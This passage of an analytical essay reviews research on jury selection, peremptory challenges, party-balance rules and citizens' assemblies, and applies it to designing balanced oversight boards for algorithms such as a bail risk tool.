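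### *Batson v. Kentucky*

Lawyers have often used race to guess how a juror will vote. In North Carolina death-penalty trials, prosecutors struck 52.6 percent of eligible Black potential jurors and 25.7 percent of all other eligible potential jurors, according to research cited by McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues in *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges*.

In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court barred prosecutors from striking prospective jurors because of their race and set out a three-step test. The defendant must first point to facts that suggest discrimination. The prosecutor must then give a reason unrelated to race. Finally, the judge decides whether the prosecutor struck the juror because of race. Later rulings applied the test to strikes based on sex and to strikes by defense lawyers.

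The test is easy to evade because almost any neutral reason, even an implausible one, satisfies the second step. The judge then has to work out the lawyer's real motive, which the lawyer may not fully know. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the ruling but warned that only abolishing peremptory challenges would end the discrimination.

Defendants have rarely won on this ground. McMurdie and colleagues report that Arizona's appeals courts found a violation in 4.4 percent of the cases in which they considered one, and sent another 2.5 percent back for more findings. Some of the failed claims may have been weak, but even strong ones can take years. In Thomas Miller-El's case, prosecutors struck 10 of the 11 eligible Black members of the pool. He won in the Supreme Court in 2005, after 17 years of litigation. By Justice Stephen Breyer's count, only six of the 23 judges who had taken part had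 found a violation.

A ban on rejecting people for bad reasons would probably work no better for an oversight board than for a jury. A company could reject every former defendant as a poor fit for the team, and nobody could prove that it had another motive. Washington and California try to address this problem for juries by listing reasons that are presumed invalid.

### Striking people for their politics

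*Batson* does not protect prospective jurors from being struck for their politics. According to Jolly, no court has extended the ruling to party membership, and no state that has widened its protections has included party. A prosecutor could therefore admit to striking someone for being a Republican. Most judges won't let lawyers ask jurors about their party, but lawyers can look up voter registrations and old social media posts. Lawyers in Donald Trump's 2024 hush money trial searched posts going back almost a decade.

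Jolly thinks lawyers should still be allowed to strike jurors for their politics, and that judges should let them ask about party directly. In his view, peremptory challenges exist so that the people on trial can trust the jury, and a defendant may reasonably fear a juror who despises his party. The law professor Cheryl Bader argues instead that such strikes violate prospective jurors' freedom of speech and association. No court has accepted her argument.

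Political strikes could undo Jolly's other proposal, to balance jury pools by party. In a city as Democratic as Washington, D.C., a pool of 28 people would include about two who had not voted for the Democratic candidate in 2020. Federal prosecutors, with six strikes, could remove both. The defense's ten strikes would still leave 16 Democratic voters to fill 12 seats. Even if the court sent extra summonses and found six Republicans, prosecutors could strike them all.

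A board's founders face the same problem if they balance a list of candidates by politics and then let someone veto some of them. The balance has to apply to the members who are actually seated.

### Arizona abolishes peremptory challenges

McMurdie and another Arizona appeals judge petitioned the state's supreme court in 2021 to abolish peremptory challenges. The court agreed, and on January 1, 2022, Arizona became the first state without them. England and Wales had abolished them in 1988 and Canada in 2019. Lawyers in Arizona can still challenge a juror for cause, but they must show that the juror probably can't be fair. The court also told judges to allow more questioning and to stop coaxing doubtful jurors into promising to be impartial.

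McMurdie and colleagues compared juries in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, in 2019 and 2022. To measure how much of each group the selection process removes, they subtracted the group's share of seated jurors from its share of the pool. For people of color, this gap shrank by about a third in criminal trials and a sixth in civil ones. On criminal juries, the number of jurors of color rose by 6 percent and the number of Hispanic jurors by 15 percent. On civil juries, jurors of color rose by 15 percent but Hispanic jurors fell by 4 percent.

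These changes are small in absolute terms. In 2019 about 20 percent of criminal jurors were people of color, so a 6 percent increase brings their share to about 21 percent, or roughly one more juror of color for every seven 12-person juries.

Opponents had predicted that biased jurors would stay on juries and cause more deadlocks, and that selection would take longer. Neither happened on a large scale:

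| Maricopa County | Before abolition | After abolition |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal juries that could not agree | 27 of 409 | 13 of 195 |
| Mistrials in criminal cases | 23 of 451 | 3 of 195 |
| Charges ending in conviction, of those that reached a verdict | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| Average time to choose a jury | 0.72 days | 0.78 days |
| Potential jurors needed for each one seated | 4.3 | 3.1 |

McMurdie had asked for the reform, so he was not a neutral evaluator. He and his colleagues do, however, name several other possible causes of the changes: the pandemic came between the two years, courts began using more questionnaires, and from September 2022 Arizona paid more jurors for lost wages.

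Halper and Kashner (2024), in *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race*, addressed some of these problems by comparing Maricopa County with New Mexico, which kept peremptory challenges. They collected online court records and inferred from surnames which defendants were Hispanic. They calculated how much the gap in conviction rates between Hispanic and non-Hispanic defendants changed in Maricopa County after 2021, and subtracted the change in New Mexico. Anything that affected both places equally, such as a regional shift in attitudes, should cancel out.

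Before the reform, Hispanic defendants in Maricopa County were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to be convicted by a jury, and afterward they were about 6 points less likely. The gap in New Mexico hardly changed, so Maricopa's gap fell by about 13 points relative to New Mexico's. The margin of error is wide, about 10 points either way, but other versions of the analysis gave falls of 13 to 17 points.

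Halper and Kashner found no sign that different kinds of cases were going to trial, and they found the biggest changes in courtrooms where the gap had been widest. They also found no significant change in trials decided by a judge alone, as would be expected if jury selection caused the change. This third check is less reassuring than they suggest, because the estimate has a margin of error of more than 40 points, so they could easily have missed an effect as large as the main one.

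The increase in Hispanic jurors probably doesn't explain the whole 13 points. Fewer than 20 percent of jurors in 2019 were Hispanic, so a 15 percent increase adds at most 0.36 Hispanic jurors to a jury of 12. To account for all 13 points, each additional Hispanic juror would have to narrow the gap by at least 36 points. Halper and Kashner had no data on jurors, and they suggest that other traits may have changed as well. For example, without strikes, more people who distrust the police may have stayed on juries, whatever their ethnicity. The new rules on questioning could also have contributed. The true effect may also be smaller than 13 points.

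As in Florida, the records can't show which verdicts were right. But if the estimate is even roughly correct, a rule can give opposing sides the same number of strikes and still favor one of them.

### What defendants lose

*Justice system actors' perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona* (Fradella, Spohn and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 195 legal professionals in which judges and trial lawyers disagreed about the ban. Judges tended to support it because they thought it made selection more efficient. Trial lawyers disliked losing control over who sat on the jury and thought trials had become less fair. Neither reaction is surprising, because the ban took power from lawyers and left judges to decide every disputed removal.

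The strongest objections to abolishing peremptory challenges concern defendants. Harawa, in *Complicating Racial Justice Narratives*, argues that without these challenges a defendant can't remove a juror he has good reason to fear but can't prove to be biased. The defendant also loses one of the few decisions that a criminal trial leaves to him. Harawa also doubts that abolition will do much for diversity. Many people of color are missing from the jury pool before selection begins, and prosecutors can turn to challenges for cause, which also remove jurors of color disproportionately, for example because of a bad experience with the police.

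The Maricopa figures show no rise in convictions, and Hispanic defendants seem to have done better on average. But an average can hide individual defendants who faced a hostile juror, and the figures don't measure whether defendants felt they had a fair chance. In *Evaluating the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges in Arizona*, Gordon (2024) interviewed public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, and concluded that the reform was workable, partly because of the new rules on questioning.

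Harawa also discusses eliminating peremptory challenges for one side only. This has precedent, since Congress at first gave them only to defendants in federal criminal trials. The idea is worth considering for boards, where the more powerful side usually chooses the members.

### A company's veto

A company that picks its own board has more control than any trial lawyer, who has a limited number of strikes and faces an opponent who also has some. In the ten-person example, a prosecutor who held all four strikes would remove everyone at 50 percent or below, and the jurors' average chance of voting to convict would be 71 percent instead of 57. A company that appoints every member, as Google did with its council, doesn't need strikes because it can choose the people it likes best from the whole country.

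A veto over candidates someone else proposes, such as the one Meta-appointed trustees hold at the Oversight Board, is weaker but still one-sided. It may matter even if nobody uses it, because the people proposing candidates may avoid anyone they expect the trustees to reject.

The economist Patrick Bayer has suggested a milder kind of strike for juries, according to The Duke Chronicle (2019). Lawyers would choose between whole juries instead of removing individuals, which would make it harder to exclude a small group. A board could use the same method. Suppose that a company wants nobody on its nine-member board who has attended a bail hearing, and that 14.6 percent of the public has attended one, as in the bail survey:

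| The company's role | Chance that it gets its wish |
|---|---|
| None, with nine members drawn by lot | 24% |
| It chooses between two boards of nine, each drawn by lot | 42% |
| It strikes three of 12 people drawn by lot | 91% |

Letting the company strike three candidates is almost as effective as banning people with this experience. The company still gains an advantage from choosing between two boards, but this tactic fails more often than it succeeds.

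Giving strikes to an opposing side, such as a public defender's office, would keep the company from tilting the whole board, but it would not keep people with direct experience on it. The company might strike former defendants while the public defenders struck retired police officers and prosecutors. The board would then lose most of the people who had seen bail decisions firsthand, leaving moderate members who might know very little about them.

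Arizona's approach suits a board better. The company could object to a candidate only for a stated cause, and someone outside the company would decide whether the objection was valid. The founders would have to define cause narrowly, for example as a personal stake in the board's decisions. Otherwise the company could use Harawa's point about the police to treat every former defendant's experience as proof of bias.

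### Who decides what counts as a liberal

Reserving seats by political affiliation gives another hidden strike to whoever decides who qualifies for them. On the nine-member board modeled on the bail survey, a quota of three liberals, three moderates and three conservatives guaranteed that the algorithm could use juvenile misdemeanors, but only if every member's political label was correct.

Suppose the person filling the seats wants to ban the use of juvenile misdemeanors. She fills the liberal seats with three very liberal people, the moderate seats with three liberals registered as independents, and the conservative seats with three moderates registered as Republicans. This meets the quota on paper, but on the survey's scale from 0 (very liberal) to 4 (very conservative), the three groups are at 0, 1 and 2. The board's mean is therefore 1, below the roughly 1.5 at which it would allow juvenile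 misdemeanors, so it forbids their use.

Even if candidates label themselves, the person filling the seats can still choose among them. Drawing the three conservatives by lot from all registered conservatives would limit that control much more. Conservative members or an outside conservative group could also choose them, although a group might prefer loyal campaigners to typical conservatives.

### Requiring balanced viewpoints

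The U.S. Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the membership of committees that advise federal agencies to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented." The law doesn't list viewpoints or provide a formula for dividing the seats. In practice, the agency seeking advice usually decides which viewpoints matter and who holds them.

Courts can correct an extreme imbalance. In *NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge ruled against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. Civil-rights lawyers, defense lawyers and people the police had arrested might have seen policing differently. A company would make the same mistake if it filled a bail board entirely with prosecutors.

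In the 1980s the consumer group Public Citizen complained that a federal committee on food safety had no consumer advocates. It lost in 1989, and one of the three appeals judges thought courts had no usable standard for deciding what a fair balance was. Someone has to choose which differences of opinion count, and on a food-safety committee ties to industry might matter more than party membership. If an oversight board promises "diverse viewpoints" without naming them, outsiders have very little to enforce.

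### Limits on one party's seats

Party caps are much more specific. On a typical five-member federal commission, no more than three members may belong to the same party. In *Dismantling Independence*, Chris Piper counts 33 full-time federal boards and commissions, 23 of which have some rule of this kind.

A president could try to get around a party cap by appointing people from the other party who agree with him. Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel tested this in *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), using campaign donations to estimate the ideology of 578 appointees to 23 agencies under six presidents. Appointees from the opposing party generally did differ in ideology from those of the president's own party, especially in recent decades, as the parties moved further apart. Donations don't show how appointees vote on a commission, but the findings are good evidence that party caps once brought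 in people who disagreed.

The caps may have worked partly because presidents did not make these choices alone. The Senate often considered nominees in pairs, one from each party. Piper reports that it confirmed about 90 percent of Federal Election Commission members this way through 2020. But this custom is not binding. When a reporter asked in March 2025 whether President Trump would appoint any Democrats to these bodies, his press secretary answered "No" (The Washington Times, 2025).

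By the spring of 2026, Trump had fired or tried to fire 16 Democrats from 11 bodies with party-balance rules. Piper found that nine bodies no longer had any members from the opposing party. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which should have five members, had only one, a Republican who held all its powers.

None of this required breaking a party cap. A cap of three limits how many seats one party can fill, but the president can leave the other two empty or give them to people who have just left his party. Joseph Kelliher, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, calls such a switch a "midnight conversion" in Notice & Comment's *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter for the Integrity of Future Federal Commission Decisionmaking*. Party membership matters only at the time of nomination, so a lifelong Republican could become an independent the day before.

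Congress had allowed the president to remove members of many commissions only for serious failings, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that limit for the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the reasoning probably extends to dozens of similar bodies, though the Court upheld the limit for Federal Reserve governors on the same day.

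The Court did not strike down the caps, but their legal position is now weak. Kelliher expects challengers to argue that they restrict the president's power to appoint officials. Before the ruling, Sharfman and Morgan argued in *The President Is Not Required to Appoint Officers of the Opposing Party* that caps were unconstitutional. They also pointed out that hardly anyone could sue to enforce one. A Democrat whom the president never nominated has no right to a seat, and a company under investigation would have to prove that a mixed commission would have treated it differently.

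*Slaughter* concerns the president's power over federal officials, so it would not prevent a company from promising its board political balance and secure terms. The case could matter for a federal board that made binding rules about algorithms. Either kind of board needs a minimum and maximum number of seats for each group, and members whom the appointer can't dismiss at will.

An oversight board also needs a voting rule that accounts for empty seats. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require more than a simple majority for decisions, so that the larger party would need at least one vote from the smaller. On a nine-member board split five to four, requiring six votes would do this. The requirement would have to stay at six however many seats were filled. If it were two-thirds of the members present, a company could leave the four minority seats empty and let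 the other five decide.

But under a fixed six-vote rule, a company that disliked its board could stop it from deciding anything by leaving the same four seats empty. The board could prevent this by setting a deadline of, say, 30 days for filling a vacancy. After that, the board would draw a name by lot from a list of qualified people in the missing group, and the company could not veto the result.

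## Do people accept decisions more from a mixed panel?

Keeping a board balanced takes quotas, deadlines for filling vacancies and a careful voting rule. People who think this is worth the trouble usually give two reasons. One is that a mixed panel makes better decisions, for example because its members bring up more of the facts, as Sommers's mixed mock juries did. The other is that people more readily accept a mixed panel's decisions, even ones they dislike.

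Mixing a panel could make people more willing to accept its decisions without improving those decisions, or the reverse. The mixed juries in Phoenix reached much the same verdicts as the all-white ones, but the public might still have trusted them more. A former defendant might improve a bail board's rules but make the board less popular if enough people distrust former defendants. Google's council lost its support over one appointment before it had made any decisions.

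The second claim rests on the psychological theory of procedural justice, which holds that people who think a process was fair are more likely to accept its outcome, whether or not it favors them (Freitag, 2023, *What Makes an Impartial Jury?*). One thing they look for is an impartial decision-maker. If they judge impartiality partly by who sits on a panel, its make-up should affect whether they accept its decisions.

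### Whom people choose to represent them

In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) ran two surveys asking people in the United Kingdom which of two invented assembly candidates would better represent them. In the first, 1,151 people made five choices for a general-purpose assembly and five for one on climate change. In the second, 576 other people made ten choices for a climate assembly.

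Every profile listed the candidate's gender, age group, ethnicity, disability status, education, region and type of area (urban, suburban or rural). In the first survey, the general-purpose profiles also listed a political party, and the climate profiles listed the candidate's level of concern about climate change. Profiles in the second survey listed both. For nearly every trait, a candidate had a 50 percent chance of matching the respondent, so supporters of small parties saw about as many candidates from their own party as supporters of large parties did.

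The researchers measured the importance of each trait by its mismatch effect, which is how much less often people chose a candidate who differed from them on that trait. Suppose a woman sees five pairs of candidates, with five women and five men in total, and chooses three of the women and two of the men. She has chosen 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men, so her mismatch effect for gender is minus 20 percentage points. The overall effect is the average across respondents. The researchers randomized each trait independently, so the effect of a candidate's party could not be due to age or region.

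| Candidate differs from the respondent on | General assembly | Climate assembly, party not shown | Climate assembly, both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political party | −27 points | Not shown | −19 points |
| Climate concern | Not shown | −29 points | −15 points |
| Age group | −13 points | −11 points | −8 points |
| Gender | −9 points | −7 points | −3 points |

These figures are approximate because Kalayci and colleagues plot the overall effects without listing them. The figures for age and gender are averages of the effects reported for separate respondent groups. Those for party and climate concern come from a prediction rule they tested. For party, the rule picks the candidate who shares the respondent's party and chooses at random if both or neither do. It predicted the choice correctly 63 percent of the time for the general assembly. Exactly one candidate shared the respondent's party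 in about half the pairs, so people must have chosen that candidate about 77 percent of the time, which corresponds to a mismatch effect of 27 points.

Party mattered most in the general assembly, and also in the climate assembly when the profiles showed both party and climate concern. Climate concern mattered more than any demographic trait. The second group had more traits to weigh and were different people, so the smaller effects in the last column don't mean that they cared less about being represented.

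Some groups cared more than others about particular traits. In the general assembly, a candidate of a different gender lost 12 points among women and 5 among men, and a candidate of a different age lost 21 points among people under 30. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. People who were very concerned about climate change strongly preferred candidates who felt the same, while fairly concerned people did not object as much to candidates who were more concerned than they were.

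No single trait determined people's choices. For the climate assembly with both party and climate concern shown, a model with learned weights for each demographic trait predicted 60 percent of choices correctly. Adding party raised this to 66 percent, adding climate concern instead raised it to 65 percent, and adding both raised it to 69 percent. Climate concern therefore improved the predictions even when the model already included party.

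The question's wording may have inflated the importance of similarity in general. Respondents had to say who would better represent them "as someone who shares a similar background, experiences, and concerns." The introduction had already told them that someone with a similar background can represent people who don't take part. But this wording should have favored demographic traits at least as much as politics, so it probably doesn't explain why politics came out ahead.

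None of the profiles mentioned direct experience. At the end of the second survey, the researchers asked what other traits would help, and 261 people wrote an answer. Twenty-seven named qualities such as listening and openness, 20 named occupation or work experience, and nine named upbringing or life experience. Only two mentioned anything like criminal history or having been a crime victim. People asked about a climate assembly have little reason to think of the courts, so their answers aren't evidence that they would object to former defendants on a bail board. Still, these surveys, like the bail survey, support political seats better than experience seats.

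### What party quotas miss

Organizers often hope that quotas on a few traits will also balance a panel on traits they did not measure. Kalayci and colleagues tested this by treating their 1,151 first-survey respondents as a pool of volunteers and drawing panels of 40 from it. They drew 250 panels by each of four methods: purely random selection, and stratified lotteries with quotas on the seven demographic traits, on those traits plus party, or on those traits plus party and climate concern. They then compared the spread of climate concern on each panel with that in the pool.

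Their measure of error is half the sum of the differences between the panel's share and the pool's share at each of the four levels of concern. Multiplying this by 40 gives the number of members the organizers would have to replace to make the panel match the pool.

| How the panels were drawn | Mean error | Members to replace, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.0939 | 3.8 |
| Demographic quotas | 0.0945 | 3.8 |
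| Demographic and party quotas | 0.0910 | 3.6 |
| Demographic, party and climate-concern quotas | 0.0353 | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas did nothing to control the mix of climate concern on a panel, and party quotas did almost nothing. Party accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in whether someone in the pool was very concerned about climate change. Concern differed between parties, with 69 percent of Green supporters very concerned compared with 15 percent of Reform UK supporters, but it also differed a great deal within them. Labour had the most supporters in the pool, and 45 percent of them were very concerned while another 45 percent were only fairly concerned. A quota can fix the number of Labour supporters on a panel, but it leaves to chance how many of them are very concerned.

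The researchers repeated the test with panels of 20, 60 and 80 people and with looser and tighter quotas. Direct quotas on climate concern always beat random selection, while the other quotas sometimes improved on it and sometimes did worse. The exact errors apply only to this pool, and quotas on a trait more closely tied to party might do better.

A bail board balanced by party could likewise be lopsided in its views on juvenile records. Its founders could ask candidates how fair it is to count juvenile misdemeanors and set quotas for each answer. This might suit a panel that meets once to answer that question, but a standing board will face questions nobody foresaw when its members were chosen. Party may be the best criterion available for a standing board, even though it is a poor substitute for an opinion on a specific question.

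### How people judge whole panels

Kalayci and colleagues asked respondents to judge individuals rather than whole panels, which is the main limitation they acknowledge. Someone who prefers a representative from her own party may not want an entire panel from that party. Similarly, one respondent doubted that ethnicity, gender or disability mattered for representing her personally, but she still wanted those groups to be present.

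Evidence from Northern Ireland suggests that many people make this distinction. In March 2019, 49 residents met for a day in Belfast to discuss whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland. Researchers later described the meeting to 1,018 other people and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it was to include various groups. Unionists, who want to stay, gave an average of 8.7 for including unionists and 7.8 for including nationalists, who want to leave. Nationalists gave 8.4 for their own side and 7.9 for the other. Both groups slightly favored their own side but still thought it important to include their opponents. People cared much less about including politicians, who got 4.3.

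Respondents to the same survey rated, on an 11-point scale, how far the 49 participants seemed to be "people like me." Each extra point was associated with 0.57 points more willingness to accept the meeting's outcome, after accounting for respondents' own views on staying in the United Kingdom. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the idea of a citizens' assembly may have been more likely to see its members as similar to themselves.

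Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* reports an experiment, run in late 2022 with 1,308 people in Ireland, that varied a panel's make-up and kept everything else the same. Participants read about a proposal to pay every adult €200 a week in place of most welfare benefits, and said whether they supported it. They then read that parliament had decided against their wishes. One group read only that, while the others also read that a randomly selected panel had considered the proposal first and had also decided against their wishes.

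Germann varied how well this invented panel matched the population. In one version it matched closely. In the others it had either too many university graduates or too many people who had started out on the opposite side from the respondent, by 5 or 20 percentage points. Respondents then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision. The table shows the changes compared with parliament deciding alone:

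| Panel consulted before parliament decided | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Closely matches the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 20 points too many graduates | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 5 points too many opponents | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 20 points too many opponents | −0.01 | −0.01 |

A gain of 0.17 is about 60 percent of a standard deviation, which is large for a few sentences of text. A five-point bias cut the gain in fairness roughly in half. A 20-point surplus of opponents wiped out the gains, while a 20-point surplus of graduates did not. Graduates showed no sign of preferring a panel with extra graduates.

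These standards are demanding for a small board. On a board of 20, each seat is five percentage points. If a question splits the public evenly and the board is drawn by lot without quotas, about half of all boards will overrepresent one side by at least ten points, and 12 percent will do so by at least 20. The closest split on a board of nine is five to four, which overrepresents one side by 5.6 points. People may well see that board as balanced, though, since no closer split is possible.

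Germann also told his respondents the exact size of the bias, which few people know about a real panel. He notes that the Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 had too many middle-class and highly educated members, and that Irish media hardly discussed this.

Researchers in Luxembourg got a weaker result when they gave people true information about a real panel. In 2022, while the national climate assembly was still meeting, they surveyed 2,250 residents. A control group read only a basic description of the assembly. Six other groups each read the same description plus one fact about the members, for example that 80 percent of them were satisfied with the government, compared with 60 percent of the public. Everyone then rated how likely they were to accept the recommendations of an assembly like this one. The control group averaged 6.2 out of 10, and none of the other groups differed significantly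 from it.

Some people in Luxembourg did react when information contradicted their earlier opinion of the assembly. Among those who had not been willing to accept its recommendations a few months earlier, acceptance rose from 5.9 to 6.4 when they learned that its mix of nationalities matched the population's. Among those who had been willing, acceptance fell when they learned that it had too few people with little education, or too many government supporters or environmentalists. But the researchers looked at many subgroups, so a few differences of this size could be due to chance.

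Whether participants had just lost probably explains much of the contrast with Ireland. In Germann's experiment everyone had, and the most damaging bias was always the one that favored the winning side. In Luxembourg the assembly had made no recommendation yet, so nobody had a loss to explain. The Irish study also compared having a panel with having none, whereas everyone in Luxembourg was judging a panel.

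An experiment in Finland with 2,992 people had similar results to the one in Luxembourg. Telling people about the composition, organizer or competence of a real citizens' jury on climate policy had no effect on their general trust in it, but reading its recommendations and the reasons for them raised trust. In a smaller experiment, 306 people read about an invented public forum on nuclear power. They were no more willing to accept its recommendations when it was diverse in opinions as well as demographics.

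### When the verdict matters more

Experiments on juries also suggest that people pay more attention to who made a decision when they have reason to doubt it. Ellis and Diamond (2003), in *Race, Diversity, and Jury Composition*, presented evidence that a jury loses legitimacy when it does not seem impartial. *Diversity and the Civil Jury* (Carbone and Plaut, 2014) describes Ellis and Diamond's experiment, in which adults eligible for jury service read about a criminal trial where a racially mixed or single-race jury either convicted or acquitted the defendant. People rated the trial as fairer with a mixed jury if the defendant was convicted, but the jury's make-up made no difference if the defendant was acquitted.

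This pattern makes sense if people worry mainly about a jury being prejudiced against a defendant, because an acquittal does the defendant no harm that they could blame on prejudice. For a bail board, the equivalent of a conviction would be a decision to let the algorithm count a factor against defendants. If the result carries over, including former defendants or people of color on the board would raise public acceptance of that decision more than acceptance of a decision to forbid the factor's use.

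Carbone and Plaut report that in a survey taken after O.J. Simpson's acquittal, 67 percent of respondents agreed that racially diverse juries reach fairer decisions than single-race juries. The question was about juries in general, so it can't show how many respondents would have changed their minds about a particular verdict if the jury's racial makeup had been different.

Carbone and Plaut argue that a jury's make-up affects acceptance only among people who think group differences matter. Someone who believes race doesn't affect how jurors judge has no reason to trust a mixed jury more. On this account, acceptance depends on what people believe about jurors, whether or not those beliefs are true. Political balance might therefore win more acceptance in a country where people think party shapes every judgment than in one where they don't.

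Freitag tested race more directly with a sample that was half Black and half white. In one experiment, people chose the members of an impartial jury, and they picked more Black jurors if they knew the defendant was Black. In the other, people read descriptions of trials and rated juries made up mostly of one race as less fair than mixed ones, whatever the defendant's race. The difference was larger for mostly white juries than for mostly Black ones. They also rated mixed juries as fairer than juries whose race Freitag didn't specify. The study was an undergraduate thesis, but Freitag registered the plan in advance. The results fit the evidence from Northern Ireland that people want a mixture, not just members who resemble one side.

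The effect was limited to the individual trial. People who thought a jury was unfair generally did not see the courts as less legitimate. Similarly, a well-composed panel might help people accept one bail decision without making them trust the company that sells the algorithm.

Acceptance also depends on whether decision-makers follow a panel's advice. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports an earlier Irish experiment in which politicians sometimes did not follow an invented panel's recommendations. According to Germann's later summary, the gains in legitimacy can vanish when they don't. A board like Meta's can only advise on rules, so if the company rejects its advice, it may lose whatever acceptance the board's membership had won.

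These experiments suggest that composition matters most to people who have lost and who know that the panel favored the other side. This is a fairly good argument for political balance on a board that sets rules. If a bail board forbids the use of juvenile misdemeanors, the objectors will tend to be conservatives, and if it allows them, the objectors will tend to be liberals. The founders can't know who will lose, so they have a reason to include both. The argument for including people with direct experience is weaker, because none of these experiments varied whether panel members had it. The experiments also studied juries and citizens' panels rather than boards that oversee algorithms, and their participants were members of the general public, not people whose own cases a panel had decided.

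### Winning acceptance by appearance

One objection is that if people trust a panel because of who appears to be on it, a company can win their trust just by publishing the members' photographs and biographies. An American Bar Association article gives public reassurance as one reason for diverse juries and describes it as a matter of "optics." Anyone who trusted the juries in the Phoenix experiment because they were mixed would have been relying on something that hardly affected the awards. Critics made a similar complaint about the distinguished scholars on Meta's board.

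Supporters of mixed panels can reply that outsiders have little besides a panel's membership to judge it by. They can't sit in on the discussion and often can't tell whether a decision was right, but they can see whether one side had most of the seats. Someone who loses before a panel full of opponents can't tell whether the evidence or the membership decided the case, so it is reasonable for them to accept the decision less. Making a panel more mixed can improve what it does as well as how it looks. Ellis and Diamond recommended better lists of potential jurors and a geographic adjustment to improve both "the appearance and reality of jury impartiality."

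The reply gives a reason to care about composition, but it doesn't show that acceptance is evidence of good decisions. A company could still seat three former defendants, ignore them, and win public approval. The public might not find out, just as the Irish assembly's bias went unnoticed.

A board could make this kind of deception harder by publishing how each member voted and how often an objection from a former defendant, a conservative or a liberal changed a draft. If one group's objections never changed anything, outsiders could ask why. The board should also publish the full reasons for its decisions. The Finnish experiment suggests that reading a panel's reasons increases trust, and outsiders can check those reasons for mistakes.

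## Where the comparison with courtrooms fails

A board can publish its reasons, which a jury normally doesn't do. This and other differences determine how much of the jury research applies to boards. Some make members' politics or experience matter more on a board than on a jury, and others make them matter less.

### Finding facts and setting rules

Jurors apply law that others have made, while a bail board considering whether an algorithm may count juvenile misdemeanors is often writing the rule itself.

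Evidence constrains a rule-setting board less than it constrains a jury, which strengthens the prediction that members' politics will affect decisions. In the felony trials that Lehmann and Smith studied, the evidence affected verdicts much more than the jury's make-up did. For a board, evidence can show how often people with juvenile misdemeanors miss court, but not whether it is fair to hold a teenager's shoplifting against him when he is 30.

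The same difference makes a finding about discussion less applicable to boards. Sommers's mixed juries mentioned more case facts and made fewer mistakes about them, but a board writing a rule has no fixed set of facts to get right. The mock juries in Phoenix are a closer match, since no formula determines how severely to punish a company. Their racial make-up had no detectable effect on verdicts. But that experiment was about race rather than party, so the bail survey is still the main evidence that politics matters more for rules than for verdicts.

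### One defendant or everyone

A verdict applies to one defendant, while a board's rule applies to everyone the algorithm scores. In the earlier example of nine-member boards drawn by lot, about 12 percent would lean far enough left to forbid the use of juvenile misdemeanors.

If a new board decided each of 1,000 defendants' cases, about 120 defendants would have their misdemeanors ignored, and chance would seldom move that number below 100 or above 140. If one board set the rule for all 1,000, there would be a 12 percent chance that the algorithm ignored everyone's misdemeanors and an 88 percent chance that it ignored nobody's. The expected number is 120 either way, but with only one board, chance can't average out as it does over many juries. This strengthens the case for setting a board's political balance in advance instead of leaving it to chance.

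A board can find out how its rule works. After a year it could check whether more defendants were missing court than before, and change the rule if so. A jury disbands after its verdict and can't correct it. An unbalanced board therefore does less lasting damage if it has to review its rules on a fixed date, using data from the system.

### Members who stay

Jurors are strangers who meet for one trial, but board members work together for years and can form alliances. If three members of a nine-member board always vote together, and each of the other six is equally likely to vote either way, the three will be on the winning side 89 percent of the time. A single member whose eight colleagues are each equally likely to vote either way would be on the winning side only 64 percent of the time. Reserved seats could produce a group like this, especially if one organization nominates everyone who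 holds them. Long service probably strengthens the effect of politics by giving members time to form such alliances. Swedish lay judges, who also serve for years, are a better comparison than jurors.

Long service also makes lobbying worthwhile. On a board that usually splits five to four, a company that wins over one member of the majority can change every close decision until that member's term ends. Winning over a juror would affect one trial. If the seats are labeled by political affiliation, a lobbyist knows whom to approach and which arguments to use.

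The effect of long service on persuasion is less clear. In Gothenburg, the newer lay judges seemed to change their votes the most, which suggests that colleagues become harder to influence the longer they serve. In Cook County, the gap in sentences shrank as the court employed more Black judges, which suggests that influence can build up. A former defendant on a board would have years to earn colleagues' trust, but might also come to see bail the way the vendor's briefings present it.

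### One side's information

Jurors hear from a prosecutor and a defense lawyer, and each has a reason to expose what the other leaves out. A board often hears mainly from the company it oversees. Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI models to moderate content, and said the models could work in 98 percent of the languages people use online. In response, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the four co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), urged the company to publish its test results, including how the models performed in different cultures and conflict zones. Without those results, outsiders have little way to check Meta's claims.

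Diversity of any kind helps a board less when its members all depend on one source. Suppose that each of five members has a 70 percent chance of judging a technical claim correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right 84 percent of the time. If all five rely on a company test that is right 70 percent of the time, the majority will be right only as often as the test. Replacing a liberal with a conservative would not improve the majority's accuracy, because both would rely on the same test.

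One reason to keep people with direct experience off a jury is that lawyers can't question what a juror says in the jury room. On a board without opposing lawyers, the argument reverses, because nobody is questioning the company's account and an experienced member can. A former defendant might notice, for example, that a vendor's figures count someone as having missed court when the jail had failed to bring him. He probably couldn't tell whether the error rate was right, so the board would need its own tests for that.

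### Majority votes

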